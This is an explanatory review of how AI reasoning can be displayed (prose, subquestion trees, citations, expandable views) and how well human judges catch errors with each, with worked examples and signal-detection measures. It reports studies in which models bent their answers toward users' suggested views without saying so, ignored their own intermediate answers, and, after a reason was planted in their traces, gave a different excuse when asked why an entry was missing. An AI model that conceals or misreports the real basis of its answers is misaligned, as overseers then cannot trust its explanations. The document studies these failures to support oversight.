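# Subquestion Trees, Prose Reasoning, Cited Evidence and Expandable Views: Which Way of Showing AI Reasoning Exposes Wrong Answers?

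## What are the formats, and how can we tell which one helps?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that generates text. Many current models generate a long stretch of text, called the reasoning trace, between the question and the final answer. Developers first got models to do this because it made the answers more accurate. As Lim, Shin and Hong note in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), people now also read the trace to decide whether to believe the answer. Sometimes another model reads it. The judge is the person or model that decides whether the answer is right.

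A judge can see the same reasoning in several formats, four of which matter here. A prose chain of thought is one continuous step-by-step text. A subquestion tree breaks a question into smaller ones, each with its own answer, and any of these may split again. Cited evidence attaches passages or facts to the claims in an answer. An on-request view hides detail until the reader opens it. We need to find out which format makes a wrong answer easiest to catch, and which makes it easiest to find the step where the reasoning went wrong.

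### One mistake, shown four ways

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its displays with the problem of finding the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet.

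Now suppose the model converts 120 inches to 12 feet and answers 60. This is an easy slip because 12 is both the number of inches in a foot and 120 without its zero. Researchers often insert a mistake like this, called a planted error, into otherwise correct reasoning so that they know exactly where it is.

In prose, the reasoning looks like this:

> The floor is 10 tiles wide and each tile is 6 inches, so the width is 60 inches, which is 5 feet. It is 20 tiles long, so the length is 120 inches, which is 12 feet. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

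All the working is there, in order. The two conversions are close together, and a reader who compares them may notice that doubling the inches should have doubled the feet. But nothing marks where one step ends and the next begins, or which later steps depend on which earlier ones, so the reader has to work that out. This takes almost no effort for three sentences, but real traces can be very long.

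As a subquestion tree:

- What is the area of the floor in square feet? 60
  - How wide is the floor in feet? 5
    - How wide is it in inches? 60
    - How many feet are there in 60 inches? 5
  - How long is the floor in feet? 12
    - How long is it in inches? 120
    - How many feet are there in 120 inches? 12

The tree puts the faulty step on its own line, where anyone can check it without knowing about the bathroom. The branches also show that the length and the area are wrong but the width is correct. The tree doesn't explain why the problem was split this way, and it never shows the width being multiplied by the length. It also has no line for a question the model should have included but didn't. If the floor had an alcove that the model overlooked, every line in the tree could be correct and the total would still be wrong.

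Some question-and-answer formats have no branches. In least-to-most prompting, one of the methods that Lim and colleagues compare, the model breaks a problem into an ordered list of subproblems and carries each answer forward to the next. The bathroom problem would become a short sequence that keeps the tree's separate questions but doesn't show which ones depend on which others.

With cited evidence, the reader might see this:

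> The floor is 5 feet wide and 12 feet long, so its area is 60 square feet.
>
> Evidence: "10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 six-inch tiles long" (the question); "1 foot = 12 inches" (a conversion table).

Both pieces of evidence are genuine and relevant, but neither supports a length of 12 feet. This format helps readers catch false inputs. If the model had assumed eight-inch tiles, a reader could catch the mistake by checking the first quotation. But the format leaves out the steps between the evidence and the claim. The figure of 120 inches never appears, so a reader who wants to check the length must do the calculation themselves.

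An on-request view might open like this:

> Area: 60 square feet
>
> ▸ Width: 5 feet
>
> ▸ Length: 12 feet

Clicking on the length shows the rest of the calculation: 20 × 6 inches = 120 inches, and 120 inches = 12 feet. Until then, the reader sees the wrong length but not the step that produced it. A sharp reader could still notice that 20 tiles are exactly twice 10 tiles, while 12 feet is more than twice 5. Other readers have to open the right line to find the error. The advantage is that the display is short enough to take in at once.

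The on-request view overlaps with the other formats, because a click can reveal prose, a tree or a set of citations. Hippo, the prototype that Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Interactive Reasoning*, arranges a model's reasoning as a tree whose branches collapse into summaries. It also highlights the parts of the tree that correspond to a sentence in the final response. This resembles citation, except that the links lead to the model's own reasoning rather than an outside source. The system in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) groups steps into labelled sections, and clicking a step marked as erroneous shows its premises and some diagnostic evidence about the error. This gives the reader a separate assessment of the reasoning, which is a different kind of help from a change of format. According to *ReTrace* (2025), which reorganises finished traces into visual phases, current interfaces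 often either dump the reasoning on the user or hide it.

### Generation, layout and interaction

The bathroom example is artificially simple because the mistake stays the same throughout. In practice, a comparison between formats can change how the model generated the reasoning, how the interface lays it out, and what the reader can do with it. Studies often change two or three of these together, so nobody can tell which one made the difference.

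The choice of format first affects what the model writes. A model told to answer through subquestions produces a different text, not just its usual text with new line breaks, and that text may be longer or contain different mistakes or none. Lim and colleagues use a separate prompting method for each of their six formats, and they acknowledge that length, wording and level of detail may partly reflect the prompts. If readers do well with one format, its layout may have helped them, or the model may have written more clearly under that prompt.

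Zhou and colleagues guard against this by fixing the content first. A model writes one version of each solution, with tags for the facts, steps, formulas and calculations, and a second stage turns that version into four displays: plain text, highlighted text, a code-like listing and a graph. This isolates presentation much better, but the three interactive displays also have a problem summary, a two-panel layout, colours that follow each variable and controls for moving through the steps, all of which the plain text lacks. If the graph does better than plain text, the cause could be the arrows, the colours or the buttons.

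*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) proposes a design that changes all three. The prompt makes the model write self-contained steps, each with labelled parts such as a goal, a premise and a partial result. The interface separates the steps visually, and the reader can click on a part to see what it depends on, or correct a step and have the model regenerate everything after it. These features support one another, so combining them makes sense in a product, but because they all change at once, the design provides very little evidence about layout. Letting readers correct steps complicates the comparison further, because they are then changing the answer as well as judging it. Hippo's users can also edit, delete or add branches before they see the final response.

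The distinction matters for anyone who wants to act on the results. If layout does the work, a developer can take traces that already exist and display them better. If generation does the work, the model itself has to answer differently, and that may alter how often it is right. A clean test would show the same text, with the same error, as a paragraph and as a tree, and give each version to some readers with interactive controls and to others without them. (Faithfulness, the degree to which the displayed reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer, is a separate matter. The 12 feet is wrong either way.)

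### Measuring how well a judge judges

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers, or of faulty pieces of reasoning, that a judge flags as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers, or of sound pieces of reasoning, that the judge flags as wrong. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge can get a perfect detection rate by rejecting everything or avoid all false alarms by accepting everything.

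Localisation means naming the step at which the reasoning goes wrong. It is a separate skill from detection, because a reader can catch a wrong answer without knowing where the mistake is. For example, someone could reject the answer of 60 square feet without reading any of the reasoning, by calculating that 200 tiles of a quarter of a square foot each cover 50 square feet. Localisation is also awkward to compare across formats, because the formats divide the reasoning into pieces of different sizes. In the prose version, "the second sentence" is a correct reply, although that sentence also contains a correct multiplication. The tree has seven lines, and two of them give the length as 12 feet. The mistake is made in the lower line and carried into the upper one, so researchers have to decide in advance whether to give credit for naming the upper one.

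Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI answer. If judges can only accept or flag an answer, the overreliance rate is 100% minus the detection rate, so a judge who flags 70% of wrong answers accepts the other 30%. Many studies allow other responses. Lim and colleagues, for instance, let participants reply that they cannot determine whether there is an error, and a participant who does so has neither caught the mistake nor accepted it. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting correct advice.

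Combining these measures into a single accuracy score can be misleading. For example, a suspicious reader and a trusting reader might each judge the same 100 answers, 50 of which are wrong.

| | Suspicious reader | Trusting reader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (of 50) | 45 | 35 |
| Right answers flagged (of 50) | 15 | 5 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | 5 | 15 |
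| Discrimination, d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Leaning, c | −0.38 | +0.38 |

Both readers are 80% accurate, but the trusting one accepts three times as many wrong answers. Those errors matter most if the answers are drug doses, but the suspicious reader's 15 false alarms may be the bigger problem if an expert has to spend an afternoon rechecking each flagged answer.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say "yes". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the method. Applied to AI answers, it works as follows. Each answer arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, since some wrong answers look fine and some right ones look odd. The reader flags anything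 above a personal threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong answers and for right ones, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the detection rate (psychologists call it the hit rate) and F is the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 30% becomes −0.52. For the suspicious reader, d′ is 1.28 + 0.52, or 1.81 if the terms aren't rounded first. For the trusting reader, it is 0.52 + 1.28, which is the same. A d′ of zero means the reader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

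The position of the threshold has its own measure:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

With flagging as the "yes" response, a negative c means a leaning towards flagging and a positive c a leaning towards acceptance.

Accuracy mixes discrimination with bias. When half the answers are wrong, accuracy equals 0.5 + (H − F)/2, so it depends only on the gap between the two rates. A University of Birmingham teaching handout gives this formula alongside the one for d′. A third reader who flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones would also score 80%, but would have a d′ of only 1.68, according to the lookup table in MRC CBU's *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*. The first two readers discriminate better, but their bias lowers their accuracy to the same level.

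Accuracy also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. Suppose the two readers keep their habits but only 10 answers in 100 are wrong. The suspicious reader now gets 72 verdicts right and the trusting reader 88. With 90 wrong answers in 100, the scores swap. d′ stays the same throughout, because neither reader has become better or worse at spotting errors. So an accuracy figure from a study in which nearly every answer contains a mistake is a poor predictor of accuracy in everyday use, where most answers may be right.

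A red banner with the words "this may be wrong" above every answer would probably raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, because it would make readers warier but no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. A format that really helps should raise d′. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for studying human oversight of AI with this same distinction between people's ability to detect errors and their tendency to report them.

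The measure is free of the reader's leaning only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers cannot test this with plain yes-or-no verdicts. They need graded ratings, such as how confident the reader is. Small samples also cause problems, because a participant who flags all five of the wrong answers they see has a detection rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of answers, separately for the wrong and the right ones, but this makes a big difference to a single participant's rate, lowering it from 100% to 92% in this example.

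Papers also differ in what they call a hit or a false alarm. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. For the same set of verdicts, switching conventions leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c, so a negative c in that paper means a leaning towards accepting the AI's advice.

### Liking a format and judging well with it

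Researchers can also ask people what they think of a format. This is easy to do, and the replies are useful because a format can't help people who refuse to use it. But these opinions can't replace a test of whether the format helps people find errors. Zhou and colleagues ask participants to rate whether a format made faulty steps easier to identify, and separately record whether the participants identified them. The results can differ. In the study by Lim and colleagues, participants did not do best with the formats they liked most.

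The bathroom tree suggests why, since it looks equally neat whether the figure in it is 12 feet or 10. A clear layout can make readers feel they have followed the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is right.

Trust needs its own measurement because more of it is not always better. It is useful when it rises for right answers and falls for wrong ones. A format that makes every answer look more trustworthy lowers readers' threshold for accepting answers without changing d′, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overreliance then increases, quite possibly among readers who report being very satisfied. Average trust ratings can show this only if researchers report them separately for right and wrong answers.

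Some of the most inventive designs are supported mainly by self-reports. Schröppel's user study measures perceived usefulness and ease of use. Pang and colleagues ask users about control, sense-making and awareness of the model's assumptions. These measures suit their system, Hippo, which is for decisions with uncertain trade-offs. Their worked example, choosing where to travel over spring break, has no wrong answer for a reader to catch, so it can't be used to measure how often readers detect errors.

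## How is an answer split into subquestions, and does the split show how the model reached it?

The bathroom tree could have been made in two ways. The model might have written all the questions and answers in a single pass, with the whole problem in view. Or a developer might have sent "How many feet are there in 120 inches?" to a fresh copy of the model that hadn't seen the bathroom problem. The tree would look the same either way. But a problem often includes things that can sway a model without appearing in its reasoning, such as a remark about which answer the user expects, and the remark can't influence a copy that never sees it. So for anyone who wants to know why the model answered as it did, how a tree was made may matter more than its appearance.

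### Three ways to generate the reasoning

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared three methods in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. One of their sample questions is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

With ordinary chain of thought, the prompt contains the question, the answer options and an instruction to think step by step. The model writes its reasoning as one text, then gives the single most likely answer when prompted again. At every point it can draw on all the earlier text, including the question, the options, any comments from the user and its own reasoning so far.

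In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model still writes its reasoning as a single text, but splits it into subquestions and answers. It writes a subquestion ("When was the band The Shins formed?"), answers it (1996) before writing the next, and continues until it produces a marker meaning that it has finished. Everything that could influence the prose version is still in the model's context.

Factored decomposition breaks up the process itself:

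1. The model sees the full question and lists some subquestions. One of them may refer to an answer that doesn't exist yet, as in "How many feet are there in [the answer to question 1] inches?"
2. Each subquestion that can stand alone goes to the model in a separate context. The model sees that subquestion, along with some general instructions and examples, but not the original problem or the other subquestions.
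3. The subanswers come back, and the model updates its list by filling in the references and rewording or dropping questions. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model signals that it has what it needs.
4. The model sees the original question again, now with all the subquestions and subanswers, and picks a final answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call this recomposition.

The paper's printed samples of the two decomposition methods contain the same two subquestions and the same two dates for the question about the bands. A reader can't tell from the text which method produced which sample.

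Least-to-most prompting, which Lim and colleagues tested with human readers, is related to these methods but answers subquestions in sequence. It carries each answer forward into later subquestions, whereas factored decomposition answers each subquestion in isolation.

### The case for separate contexts

If the user adds "I think the answer is no" to the question about the bands, that opinion can bias any sentence in a prose chain of thought. The model might give a wrong date that supports "no", or discuss a doubt it would otherwise have skipped, without mentioning the user's opinion.

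In a factored decomposition, the copy of the model that answers "When was the band Paramore formed?" does not see the user's opinion. The opinion can affect the final answer only through the model's choice and wording of subquestions or through the way it combines the subanswers. A reader can inspect both. The subquestions are written out, and if the subanswers are 1996 and 2004 but the final answer is "no", that answer clearly does not follow from them.

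Radhakrishnan and colleagues also expected that splitting a question would make the model rely more on its own reasoning. The dates when two bands formed are clearly relevant to which came first, whereas a paragraph of prose can ramble without affecting the model's conclusion.

### What the 2023 experiments measured

The study tested models by changing their prompts or reasoning and recording whether their answers changed. No human readers tried to find errors in the reasoning.

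The experiments used 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. HotpotQA questions need several facts, and the experiments used only the yes-or-no ones. StrategyQA questions require steps the question doesn't state, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. The experiments used one model, which came from the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, and had further training on human feedback. Each method's prompt included worked examples based on the same 14 questions.

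In two of the tests, the researchers altered the model's reasoning. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer. If the model gives its usual answer after seeing only a little of the reasoning, it probably didn't need the rest. In the corruption test, they had the model insert a mistake into one step, let it rewrite everything after that step, and checked whether the final answer changed. An unchanged answer suggests that the model was ignoring its reasoning.

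In the other two tests, the prompt was biased toward particular answers. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in the other, the correct option in every worked example was A, which might lead the model to keep choosing A. A drop in accuracy is evidence of unfaithfulness if the reasoning never mentions the bias, and the researchers found no mention of either bias in the samples they checked.

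| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score (higher means the model needs more of its reasoning) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after corruption | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer, in points | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every example has the answer A, in points | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

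Factored decomposition did best on every test of faithfulness. The row on suggested answers is the most informative, because single-pass decomposition did worse there than plain prose. Writing subquestions did not by itself make the model less swayed by the user's opinion, but answering them in separate contexts greatly reduced that influence without eliminating it. The methods differed very little on the test with the A answers, and the researchers attributed the small gain to noise.

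The evidence that chain-of-thought decomposition is more faithful than prose reasoning is weaker. Compared with prose, its answers changed much more often when the reasoning was corrupted and about as often when it was truncated, but they were more easily swayed by the prompt. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank it above prose by rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1 and averaging the results, but they don't argue for weighting the measures equally.

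The truncation result may also depend partly on where the deciding information appears. The conclusion can appear halfway through prose, but a list of two dates doesn't show which band came first until the second date is given. Cutting the list short therefore does more damage, even if the model relies equally on both kinds of text.

The corruption figures look low for all three methods. The researchers judged that more than two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer, but even with factored decomposition, only a third of the answers changed. If the two-thirds estimate holds for that method, about half or more of the errors that should have changed the answer did not. In some of these cases, the model may have corrected the mistake when it rewrote the later steps.

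Still, the higher sensitivity is useful to someone looking for errors. If a wrong subanswer usually leads to a wrong final answer, finding one is good evidence that the final answer is wrong. A faulty step is much weaker evidence when most of what the model writes doesn't affect its answer.

However, factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than prose reasoning, which is about 50 more wrong answers over the 1,200 questions. The same model got 79.7% with worked examples and no reasoning, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the improvement from prose reasoning. One cause is that separate contexts keep out information the model needs as well as information that might bias it. In the samples, the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original problem, got no useful answer, and asked it again.

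Another of their experiments shows that lost information can be mistaken for better reasoning. On questions in which users first described their own views, factored decomposition disagreed with the user 14.7% of the time, against 4.7% for prose. A model that ignored the user's views would disagree about half the time, so decomposition came closer to that rate. The researchers concluded that this was probably because the model, which was openly trying to agree with the user, had failed to carry the user's views into its subquestions. They therefore did not count the result as evidence of faithfulness.

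These results all come from one model that predates most of today's reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a later study that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, but that study tested only hints about what the user believed, on one set of questions. The 2023 gaps may differ in size in current models.

### Biased questions and ignored answers

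The argument for separate contexts left two routes open, and both cause trouble.

The model chooses its subquestions after reading the whole problem, including anything in it that might bias the model. If a user says they oppose a bridge and then asks whether the city should build it, the model could ask only what the bridge would cost, how long construction would take and which houses would have to go. A separate copy could answer each question accurately, and the answers would still add up to a case against the bridge, because nobody asked how many people would use it. A reader has to notice the missing question, since checking the subanswers one by one wouldn't reveal the problem. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expect less bias only if the subquestions don't contain the biasing feature. Keeping it out was probably easier in their multiple-choice tasks, where the model often asked about each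 option in turn, as its worked examples did, than it would be for an open question, which has no list of options.

In the final step, the model gets the original question again along with the subanswers, so it can ignore the subanswers and answer directly. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged this but expected the effect to be limited.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether 12 openly available models reach their final answers through their intermediate ones. It used tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate answers into a final one. In AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, each claim comes with one to seven yes-or-no subquestions, and the subanswers determine the verdict. After a model had produced its subanswers and verdict, the researchers changed some of the subanswers so that the rule gave a different verdict, and asked the model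 to decide again.

Before any change, the verdict matched the model's own subanswers in about 70% of cases on average. It matched both before and after the change in a little under half of cases. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the match rate fell from 45% to 10%. The models often didn't need the subquestions, since on average they got 82% of the verdicts right without them.

A model can reasonably reject a subanswer that someone has made false if it knows the truth. But Somov and colleagues also replaced wrong intermediate answers with correct ones, and on most of their tasks the models followed these corrections less often than they followed false replacements. Correcting one line of a tree therefore may not fix the final answer.

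Stronger instructions didn't reliably help. When the prompt told the models to treat the intermediate answers as the ultimate truth, the share of consistent AVeriTeC verdicts rose from 26% to 35% for one model and fell from 31% to 21% for another. Having an external tool apply the rule worked much better. In a test with eight models, each model only had to pass its subanswers to the tool. The gap between consistency before and after the change shrank to three percentage points or less on AVeriTeC.

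These models wrote their subanswers in one context, so the experiment resembles chain-of-thought decomposition more closely than factored decomposition. But in factored decomposition the model also sees the full question at the end, so it could take the same shortcut. The external tool is a good solution when arithmetic or simple logic can turn the subanswers into a final answer, but no fixed rule can determine whether to build the bridge.

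### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

So far the evidence comes from interfering with the reasoning. Most readers can't do that and can only try to work out from the text which steps led to which.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether 80 people could tell which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning influenced a later one. The test used 30 traces in which two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, solved 15 primary-school maths problems. For a chosen target sentence, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target again with all randomness switched off. If the new sentence meant something clearly different, the deleted one had influenced the target. Each participant answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw the trace up to the target, with four earlier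 sentences marked, and picked the one that would change the target if it were missing. They also saw the beginning of the sentence that the model would have written instead.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. None reached 50%, and those who took longer over a question did no better. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the answer they agreed on was right only about 40% of the time. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% for Qwen-3's, slightly worse than guessing.

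One of the questions helps explain why. In the trace, the model works out how far James sprints in a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints seems more obvious. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model starts planning what to find first.

This result makes sense because the problem is still in the prompt. Without the sentence about 60-metre sprints, the model can still get the number from the question, but without the other sentence it loses the cue to start listing facts. The test therefore measures what makes a model write a particular sentence next, which is not the same as what makes it reach a particular answer. A participant who picked the sentence with the number misjudged the model but understood the argument. The low scores are strong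 evidence that people can't reconstruct the process from these traces, but not that they can't find mistakes in them. The participants also saw no subquestion trees.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, uses an analogy that suggests how a text can be useful to a model without explaining what the model did. A person is solving a problem on a whiteboard, but their memory resets every ten seconds and they have time to add only one word between resets. They would write down whatever helped them continue. Much of their working would never reach the board, and an observer might misread their abbreviations. Similarly, the line "How many feet are there in 120 inches? 12" in a subquestion tree records a result but doesn't show whether the model divided wrongly or just dropped a zero.

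Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the influence of each step on the final answer, which is closer to what most readers want to know. They stopped a model partway through its reasoning, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. They did the same after adding the next step. The importance of the step, which they call its advantage, is the difference:

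A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the prompt and the reasoning so far, and a is the next step. V is the chance of reaching the original answer from s, and Q is that chance once the model has written a. In one trace, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, beginning both steps with almost the same words. The first time, the chance of reaching the original answer didn't change. The second time, the model found a sign error in the position of a point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

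The main experiments used three small Qwen3 models, with 1,800 solutions to maths problems from each. A step counted as consequential if it very probably shifted the chance by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps in the smallest model's solutions did so. (This fits with the finding of Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, that models often settle on an answer well before the reasoning ends, and that the remaining steps leave its probability unchanged.)

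Du and colleagues then asked other models to read the smallest model's solutions and pick out the consequential steps. They scored each judge on how highly it ranked those steps. Random ranking would score about 0.02, and a perfect judge would score only around 0.6 because the measurements are noisy. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that maximum on familiar problem sets and about a sixth on a new one.

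Training helped, but mostly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. On the familiar sets, the trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 for these solutions and at most 0.10 for solutions that ended in a right answer. The difference was even larger when only the 0.5% of steps that the judges ranked highest were inspected. Of those steps, 55% to 60% were consequential in the wrong solutions, compared with 8% to 16% in the right ones.

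Two problems limit how much this could help catch errors. A judge doesn't know in advance which solutions are wrong. And in many wrong solutions, the consequential step was the line where the model stated its final answer, which is easy to identify but doesn't explain the error.

A consequential step also need not be faulty, and a step that the argument depends on may have no measured importance. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model working out a logical expression. If the model would get the right answer from any point in its reasoning, no single step changes its chances, even though the answer depends on getting every part right. In the bathroom problem, the conversion to 12 feet is the only line that a reader needs to correct, but it could have an advantage of zero if the model was always going to make that mistake.

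The same measure can show that a hint in the prompt largely settled the answer before the reasoning began. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 stories about people's behaviour and asked it to judge whether each story's author was in the wrong. Without a hint, the model said the author was not in the wrong 37% of the time, and 58% of its traces contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of its traces contained such a step.

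### Planting a reason and asking about it

If a trace often leaves out what drove the answer, one might ask the model afterwards. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with thought injection, in which the researchers know the true reason because they put it in the trace.

They gave three reasoning models 50 requests for lists, each with one near-certain entry, such as Albert Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Then they inserted a reason to leave that entry out into the model's own trace. Some reasons were mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as a declaration of hatred for humans. They ran each request 100 times per model with no inserted reason, 100 times with a mild one and 100 times with an extreme one, which produced 45,000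 lists.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected entry appears, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Expected entry appears, mild reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Expected entry appears, extreme reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Model admits the mild reason when asked | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Model admits the extreme reason when asked | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

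The inserted text changed the lists greatly, so these traces do affect the model's output. This is compatible with the finding that few steps matter, because Du and colleagues measured steps that the model wrote itself. Those steps mostly continue in a direction the model was already taking, whereas Hao and colleagues forced a change of direction.

When the researchers asked why Einstein was missing, the models usually gave some other reason, such as wanting to cover more fields of science. Two details make the exact rates less certain. In the sample conversations in the paper's appendix, a system message tells the model that its thinking section is private and that the user can't see it without permission, which may have encouraged the model to withhold the inserted reason. The researchers also report asking the question after all 30,000 runs with an inserted reason, although in some of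 them the expected entry was still on the list, so there was no omission to explain. Neither detail easily explains why Qwen3-235B admitted mild reasons four times as often as extreme ones, even though both kinds removed the expected entry equally well.

The original trace plainly showed the planted reason, but the later explanation left it out. Some display formats also show text that a model writes after the fact. A tree that a model composes to justify a finished answer is more like the excuse about Einstein than like the trace, and it may omit the same things.

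### Checking the argument or explaining the answer

A reader can check whether an answer is right by treating the reasoning as an argument. If the subquestions cover everything relevant, the subanswers are true and the conclusion follows, then the answer is right, whatever happened inside the model. The evidence about faithfulness doesn't undermine this kind of checking. Subquestions may therefore still be valuable in a tree that reveals little about the model. A reader, or a judge who opens only part of a large tree, can check "How many feet are there in 120 inches?" without knowing where the 12 came from.

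Learning why the model gave an answer is a different task from checking whether the answer is correct. *RFEval* (2026), a set of tests that interfere with models' reasoning, found that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between how unfaithful a trace was and whether its answer was correct. A model can give a sound argument that played no part in its decision, or accurately show the mistake that led to its wrong answer.

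What caused the model's answer matters when the reader has to trust something they can't check. For example, a bank may want to know whether an applicant's ethnicity influenced a loan recommendation. Even a flawless argument about income and debts wouldn't show this. The bank would learn more by changing the ethnicity in the application and running the model again. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same kind of test to show that a user's suggestions influenced the model's answers.

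A reader looking for wrong answers can check two weak points of decomposition as well as the individual lines. One is the list of subquestions, which may leave something out. The other is the final step, which the reader can often redo without the model's help. In the bathroom tree, the final step is multiplying the width by the length.

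## How well do people find the first wrong step in a written solution?

A reader who checks reasoning as an argument has to find where it goes wrong. Researchers usually ask for the first wrong step, meaning the earliest step that contains an error. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *ProcessBench* why they don't ask about later steps. If a solution gives x as 2 when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to call it wrong. Asking only for the first error avoids that disagreement, but several others remain.

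### Five steps, three candidates

A cyclist rides 60 km to a town at 30 km/h and comes back by the same road at 20 km/h. What is the average speed, and how long does the whole ride take? The ride out takes 2 hours and the ride back takes 3, so the answers are 24 km/h and 5 hours. Now suppose a model writes this:

> 1. The ride is 60 km long.
> 2. Actually, it is 60 km each way, so the ride is 120 km long.
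> 3. The average speed is halfway between the two speeds.
> 4. (30 + 20) / 2 = 25, so the average speed is 25 km/h.
> 5. 120 / 25 = 4.8, so the ride takes 4.8 hours.

Step 1 is false, but step 2 corrects it, so it does no harm. Step 3 uses the wrong method. Step 4 applies that method correctly but produces the first wrong speed. Step 5 correctly divides 120 by a number that should have been 24. A careful reader could name step 1, 3 or 4 as the first wrong step. Step 3 is probably the most useful choice, because it is the earliest step that has to change for the answers to be correct.

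Omitted steps make this harder. If the model had left out step 3, the bad assumption would appear only in the formula in step 4, so readers would label step 4 as the first wrong step even though the reasoning was the same. A correct solution that jumped from the two speeds to "the average is 24 km/h" might also lead a strict reader to object to the missing working.

Labelling instructions differ on these cases. Under the rules in *VersaPRM* (2025), a good step can correct an earlier mistake, so step 2 would pass. *AutoPRM* (2024) counts every step after the first significant error as incorrect, so a labeller who considered the error in step 1 significant would also mark as wrong the step that fixes it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) gives no credit to steps that rely on an earlier error, so step 5 is wrong even though its division is correct. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tells annotators to continue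 past minor defects to the first fatal error, and *FaithSieve* (2026) looks for the earliest step that makes a proof unreliable. Both rules seem to point to step 3.

They also differ on missing justifications. Zheng and colleagues count one as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, whereas *LeanPRM* (2026), which describes a system for checking proofs, marks the first step that lacks a justification. Two readers who understand a solution equally well could therefore get different scores for finding the first error just because they followed different instructions.

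### How often do experts agree?

OpenAI released PRM800K, a large early collection of step labels, in 2023. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected the labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, to train a model to grade reasoning one step at a time. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to maths problems as positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution.

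To qualify for that phase, labellers answered 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. This threshold suggests that the researchers didn't expect near-perfect agreement, even on questions where they had marked in advance which steps someone could reasonably call incorrect. It was only an entry requirement, so it doesn't measure how accurate the labellers were.

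The labellers also had an easier job than most readers of AI answers. The researchers picked wrong solutions that their best grading model had rated highly, and only 13% of the solutions in the main phase reached the correct answer. Labellers could see the right answer, so they usually knew there was a mistake to find, whereas an ordinary reader has to work out whether there is one.

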